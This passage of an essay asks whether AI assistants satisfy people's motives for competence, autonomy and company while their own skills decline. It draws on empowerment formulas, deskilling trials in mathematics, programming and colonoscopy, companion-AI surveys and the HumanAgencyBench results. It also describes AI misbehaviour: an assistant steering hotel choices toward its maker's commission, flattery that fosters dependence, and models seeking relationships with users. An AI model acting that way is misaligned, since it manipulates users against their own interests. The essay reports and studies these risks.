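An obvious remedy is for the assistant to consider everyone's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the revised assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, users achieved significantly less of what they wanted.

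Adding up people's power also lets a large gain for one person outweigh a total loss for another. Heitzig and Potham prevent this by giving each person a score of −2^(−W), which rises more and more slowly as their power grows. Two people with 1 bit each have a total score of −1/2 − 1/2 = −1. If the robot takes away one person's last bit, that person's score falls to −1. The total is then below −1 however much power the other person gains, because the other person's score is always negative. This protects everyone's last real choice, but designers still have to decide whose power to include.

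### What to do about the pianist

A machine that had learned the proxy would give the flattering app to the man who practises every evening. One that had learned the function would try to increase his general capability, perhaps by replacing his practice with a course that opened up more careers. A machine that was still uncertain could weigh up the possibilities. This table shows how, using invented values.

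| What the machine offers | If he wants the feeling | If he wants to play | If he wants general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering app | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Piano lessons | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Career course | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the machine gives these explanations probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%. The app then has an expected value of 0.4, the course 0.14, and piano lessons 0.32 + 0.5 + 0.03 = 0.85. Lessons are best because they do reasonably well if he wants the feeling and very well if he wants to play. If asking him would reveal for certain what he wanted, the machine could always achieve 1, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.15 to ask.

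The machine's uncertainty about what he wants protects him only while it lasts. If the machine became 90% sure that he wanted the feeling, with 8% for playing and 2% for general capability, the app would score higher than the lessons, at 0.9 to about 0.81. The machine could easily become that confident by mistake if it watched him use the app but didn't check whether he believed the praise.

Staying uncertain also doesn't help if the man's true motive is missing from the machine's list. He might play because his late wife loved the piano, which fits none of the columns. The helper that chose between two wrong goals had the same weakness. Du and colleagues noted that their empowering helper would have moved the misplaced block, and they suggested combining the two methods. A machine could infer goals where it has good evidence, preserve people's options where it doesn't, and step aside when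 someone who understands the consequences decides to give options up.

The evolutionary hypothesis would be most useful to a system that learns human values for deciding when to ask people what they want. If the wish for competence evolved as a proxy, people's behaviour is most likely to mislead the system where the cues for competence no longer reliably indicate real skill, as in flattering apps and games that hand out points for very little. The system can't infer from the hypothesis whether people want the cues or the skill, because a motive's function doesn't settle what they value. But the hypothesis is a reason to check before treating three hours a day on an app as a preference.

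The machine would also have to decide whether to count abilities that people have only with its help. Heitzig and Potham's formula counts them, so people's measured power could remain high while their own skills declined. They suggest making the robot plan as if there were a small chance that it would start acting at random or against people's interests. The robot would then have a reason to teach the pianist to play without it.

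## Can an AI assistant satisfy these motives while ability declines?

Video games gave people a feeling of competence, freedom and company long before AI assistants could. The psychologists Andrew Przybylski, Scott Rigby and Richard Ryan applied self-determination theory to games in 2010. Ballou, Földes and colleagues review the research since then in *All BANG, little buck* (2026). They write that games satisfy all three of these basic needs well, and that players find a game more engaging the better it satisfies them. Someone who follows instructions all day at work can go home, explore a forest by whatever route they like and defeat a dragon that beat them yesterday.

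A player's skill at a video game is real but may be useful only in that game. In *PowerWash Simulator*, players hose the dirt off virtual vehicles and buildings. They can see at once that they have changed something, which is enough to satisfy the kind of competence motive that White called effectance, even though the change exists only in the game.

Rigby and Ryan later suggested that people are most likely to develop a gaming problem when games satisfy needs that the rest of their lives frustrates. They then play more, which leaves less time for the people and activities that could have met the same needs. In *The Basic Needs in Games (BANG) model of video game play*, Ballou and Deterding (2023) propose more broadly that games affect mental health largely by satisfying or frustrating needs, and that time spent playing does harm only when it displaces something essential, such as sleep,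 work or friends.

Ballou and colleagues tested the theory against automatic records of what people played. They followed 555 American adults for a month, using daily surveys and data from their Nintendo, Xbox or Steam accounts. They also analysed 102,000 sessions by about 9,000 players of *PowerWash Simulator*. Need satisfaction was clearly linked to how players felt, but it had little or no connection with whether they played again soon or how long they played.

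So a product that satisfies these needs doesn't necessarily draw people back, at least from one day to the next. Habit may have mattered more in the first group, who already played for about 18 hours a week. The survey was also crude, since its only question about relatedness in games asked about relationships with "other players and/or characters" and so didn't distinguish a friendship with a person from one with a fictional character.

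AI assistants raise a further problem because they can do tasks that would have made the person using them more capable. A game can take time away from piano practice or homework, but it doesn't do the homework.

### Satisfaction without the function

If the motives evolved as proxies for general capability, an assistant could satisfy each of them without providing the benefit that selection favoured:

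| Motive | What could satisfy it | What the person could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Praise, or finished work that someone else did | The skill to do the work or check it |
| Autonomy | A choice among options the assistant has selected | The ability to find other options |
| Relatedness | A companion that is always available | Ties to people who could help |
| Curiosity | Instant answers | Knowledge that lasts, and practice at finding things out |
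| Dislike of boredom | Endless entertainment | The push to look for something more useful |

An assistant can avoid this loss by suggesting options that suit the user. Suppose a man asks for three suggestions from a hundred hotels, and the value of each hotel to him is a random number between 0 and 1. If the assistant knows his tastes and suggests the hotels he would like most, the best of the three will be worth about 0.99 on average. If it suggests the three that pay its maker the most commission, and commission is unrelated to his tastes, the best will be worth only about 0.75 on average. Either way, he chooses among three hotels and may feel equally in control.

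Instant answers also may or may not lead to lasting learning. Someone who learns from an assistant that Venus is the hottest planet might go on to read about its atmosphere, or might forget the answer within hours. If curiosity is a response to a gap in knowledge, the answer satisfies it in both cases. If it responds to learning progress, an answer that leaves the person no better at anything should be less satisfying.

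To show that people's sense of competence no longer matches their ability, a study has to measure both. For example, a student might expect to get 62 on a test and get 60. After a term of using AI, she expects 70 and gets 50, so her confidence has risen while her ability has fallen. If she had expected 50, she would have lost just as much ability, but her sense of competence would still match it.

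### Do people notice when they have learned less?

School mathematics is one of the clearest cases in which they don't. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied how access to GPT-4 affected high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

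KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test. If the students without AI had averaged 60 out of 100, the chatbot users would have averaged about 50. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI.

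The students who used AI, including the high achievers, were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Bastani works. Getting a practice problem right is normally good evidence of having learned something, but it is poor evidence when a chatbot supplies the answer.

Programmers in another trial seem to have judged themselves more accurately. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper gives this as 17%, though it is closer to 15% of the total. On average, the assistant's users did not finish the tasks significantly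 faster either.

The programmers who had used AI also said they had learned less, which matched their quiz results. But they answered that survey after the quiz, which may have shown them how little they knew. Both groups reported enjoying the tasks a lot, so someone who relied on enjoyment to decide whether to use AI again would have had no warning that they were gaining less skill by using it.

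*The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) describes two other studies in which programmers misjudged themselves. In one, people with AI assistance wrote less secure code but felt more confident. In the other, a 2025 trial, experienced developers working on large, established projects took about 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. Both studies measured performance with AI, so they show that people can overestimate even their ability with the tool.

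### Losses without a measure of feeling

Other studies measured what people could do without AI but not how capable they felt. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three online experiments. In each, some participants worked with GPT-5 in a sidebar for 10 to 15 minutes, then lost it without warning and had to solve three more problems alone. The table compares their results on those three problems with the results of people who never had the AI.

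| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants who had AI could pass by copying its answers. The second version screened people with a test beforehand instead, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

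People who skip a problem may still be able to solve it. Among attempted problems, the success rates in the second version were about 79% after using AI and 83% without it. So some of the gap may reflect a loss of patience rather than skill, in a task where nobody earned more for correct answers. The people without AI had also just had more practice. The experiments therefore show that AI can displace practice, but not that it damages skills people already have. The tests also came immediately afterwards, so the effect could have worn off by the next day.

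A study of doctors comes closer to showing the loss of an established skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations carried out without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI regularly and in 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*.

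The study was observational, so something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. The analysis accounted for patients' age and sex, but the patients whom doctors examined without AI might have differed in other ways. The size of the fall is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring about deskilling.

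Some workers seem to learn from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant remained faster during outages of the assistant. It had suggested what to say, but the workers still handled the conversations and could see which suggestions worked. The students who copied answers had no such opportunity to practise.

### Control and boredom at work

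An assistant may also fail to satisfy a motive. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments in which 3,562 people did office tasks such as writing emails and performance reviews. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others worked alone throughout.

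AI improved the work people did with it, but they did no better on the next task, and sometimes slightly worse. Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025) reports that people felt more in control once they no longer had the AI, which suggests they had noticed losing control while using it. On this measure, the wish for autonomy worked as the hypothesis would predict.

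Boredom is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Fortune (2025) reports that intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20% when people switched from working with AI to working alone. If boredom tracked how much people had left to learn, writing unaided should usually have been less boring, because it gave them more practice. Perhaps the participants already wrote emails so well that neither task taught them much. An assistant could also change what people compare their work with. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people get used to finishing a task in seconds, doing it unaided feels like more effort. People would then return to the assistant out of boredom, even when practising alone would preserve more of their ability.

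### Companions and entertainment

Evidence about AI and relationships is mostly correlational. In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that these people were lonelier on average. The researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led young people to AI or AI made them lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must also have had a human friend.

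The results on scrolling through short videos and other online content look more like a case of satisfying the motive without serving its function. Six in ten respondents said they often or always scrolled when lonely, and those who coped this way found it about as helpful as others found spending time with people in person. But young people with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often, and the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Scrolling may relieve loneliness for an evening without giving anyone a friend who would help them move house. However, people presumably choose what works for them, so teenagers who prefer to scroll when lonely might get less out of time with people in person than others do.

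A randomised trial can deal with the problem that people who choose an AI companion may differ from those who don't. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions and found that the effects depended on both the strength of this behaviour and the amount of exposure. Preferences can show how appealing a companion is, but researchers also need to record how often users see their friends and whether they still have someone to call in an emergency to find out whether it replaces human relationships.

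Flattery could damage relationships more directly. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Myra Cheng and others, which reports that flattering AI made people less inclined to act for the benefit of others and more dependent on the AI. A man who has quarrelled with his sister may feel better when a chatbot tells him he was right, but he then has less reason to apologise. People don't always do what they intend, though, so he might still ring her the next morning.

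### Does ability include one's tools?

It may seem unfair to judge people by what they can do without AI, just as it would be to assess a carpenter without a saw. General capability includes what people can do with the tools they have. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* cites trials with 4,867 developers at three firms, in which those with AI completed about 26% more tasks. Humans have also long depended on things they couldn't make or understand alone. For example, some people still prepare cassava by a recipe they can't explain.

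Losing some skill can be a good bargain. Suppose a woman's power is 0.6 before she has AI and 0.9 with it, but after years of relying on it she would have only 0.4 without it. If it is available for a fraction q of the time, her average power is

0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.5q

This is higher than 0.6 whenever q is above 0.4, so she can gain on average even if the AI is unavailable more than half the time. Some of the skills she loses may also be ones she would never have needed again.

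An average doesn't show when the tool is missing, however. A doctor who can't examine patients without AI might manage well for years and then face a long outage with a full waiting room. So it is useful to test people with the AI switched off, even if they usually have it. The tests by Bastani, Liu and Budzyń and their colleagues show what ability people would have left without it.

Tools also make mistakes, and it takes skill to notice them. Suppose an AI gets 5% of tasks wrong. A user who catches four in five of its errors ends up with 1% wrong, while a user who catches none ends up with 5%. If the AI improves until it gets only 1% wrong, the same two users end up with 0.2% and 1%, so the skill matters less. Shen and Tamkin's results are worrying because the programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind the others on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI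 had met more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

Another problem is that someone else usually controls the tool. In the example above, AI adds 0.3 to the woman's power at first, but 0.5 once her own skills have declined, because she has less to fall back on. The company that owns the AI could then charge her more, or impose conditions she would once have refused. Her position is weaker even if the company never switches the AI off. An ordinary saw doesn't create this problem, because its maker can't raise the price after the carpenter has taken it home.

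This doesn't mean that people should preserve every skill. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions are worth learning because algebra depends on them, even though a calculator can do the arithmetic. By the same reasoning, people have more reason to keep skills they need for learning other things, checking a tool's work or coping in an emergency than skills that are merely traditional.

The wish for competence may protect some of these skills without extra effort. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) cites research by Khemka and Houck, who found that developers most wanted AI to take over repetitive work such as generating tests and writing documentation. Fewer wanted it to write new code, which gave them a sense of accomplishment. But the wish for competence doesn't protect skills that are both dull and important. If an assistant takes over the everyday work that maintained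 them, people lose that practice, and boredom discourages them from replacing it.

### Designing for ability

Results from the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish school suggest that designers can avoid much of the harm. Students who used it solved more than twice as many practice problems as students without AI but did about equally well on the test, so a designer who looked only at practice scores would greatly overestimate its benefit.

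How people use an ordinary assistant also seems to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted nearly all of them into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
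| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and they scored much higher. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more interested in the subject. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment, where people who asked mainly for hints later solved 76% of the problems alone, compared with 65% for those who asked mainly for answers. These people also chose how to use the AI, so the same caution applies.

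A design that relies on people to choose the harder route may not help many of them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 61% of participants with AI used it mainly to get answers. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, roughly a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after the researchers made the rules more explicit. Liu and colleagues doubt that adding a tutoring mode or limiting screen time will be enough. They want developers to train assistants for people's long-term ability as well as their immediate satisfaction, an aim that empowerment could help to formalise.

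Developers would then need a way to measure whether assistants support ability. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 AI models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated requests for each. Another AI model marked the replies. The average scores were low:

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
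| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Avoiding manipulation of the user's values | 42.1% |

In one of the learning tests, a statistics student asks for help understanding a puzzling result but doesn't want it explained directly. A model starts with ten points and loses seven for giving the answer, four for asking no guiding questions, and so on, with a minimum of zero. One model suggested an experiment the student could try and got full marks, while another explained everything and got zero.

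The student in this test has asked the model to hold back, so a model could do well simply by following instructions. The test doesn't show what the model would do for someone who just wants the answer, as most people in Liu and colleagues' experiment did. Each test also consists of a single request and reply, whereas dependence usually develops over many conversations.

Some of the scores rest on debatable ideas about agency. A model loses marks if it makes an important decision for a user who has asked it to. But in Deci and Ryan's sense of autonomy, a person who willingly lets a trusted adviser decide is still acting autonomously. People also don't agree much about which replies deserve good marks. When 468 people rated some of the replies, the agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The AI marker's agreement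 with the human average was higher, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to train models to maximise the scores.

The benchmark can still reveal changes that users might miss. Several of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, which includes declining to act as a user's romantic partner, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Whatever caused the change, it shows that a companion's behaviour can depend heavily on decisions its user has no part in. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have incentives to stop making models that refuse close relationships.

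Studies need to measure the people who use an assistant as well as the assistant itself. A better trial would follow users for months and compare them with people who had a different assistant or none. Participants would predict their scores before each test, then work with the AI, without it, and with a version that sometimes made mistakes. The tests without AI would show whether their ability had declined, the predictions would show whether they had noticed, and the faulty version would show whether they could still catch the tool's errors. The trial should also include some problems unlike any the participants had practised, because general capability includes the ability to handle unexpected problems.
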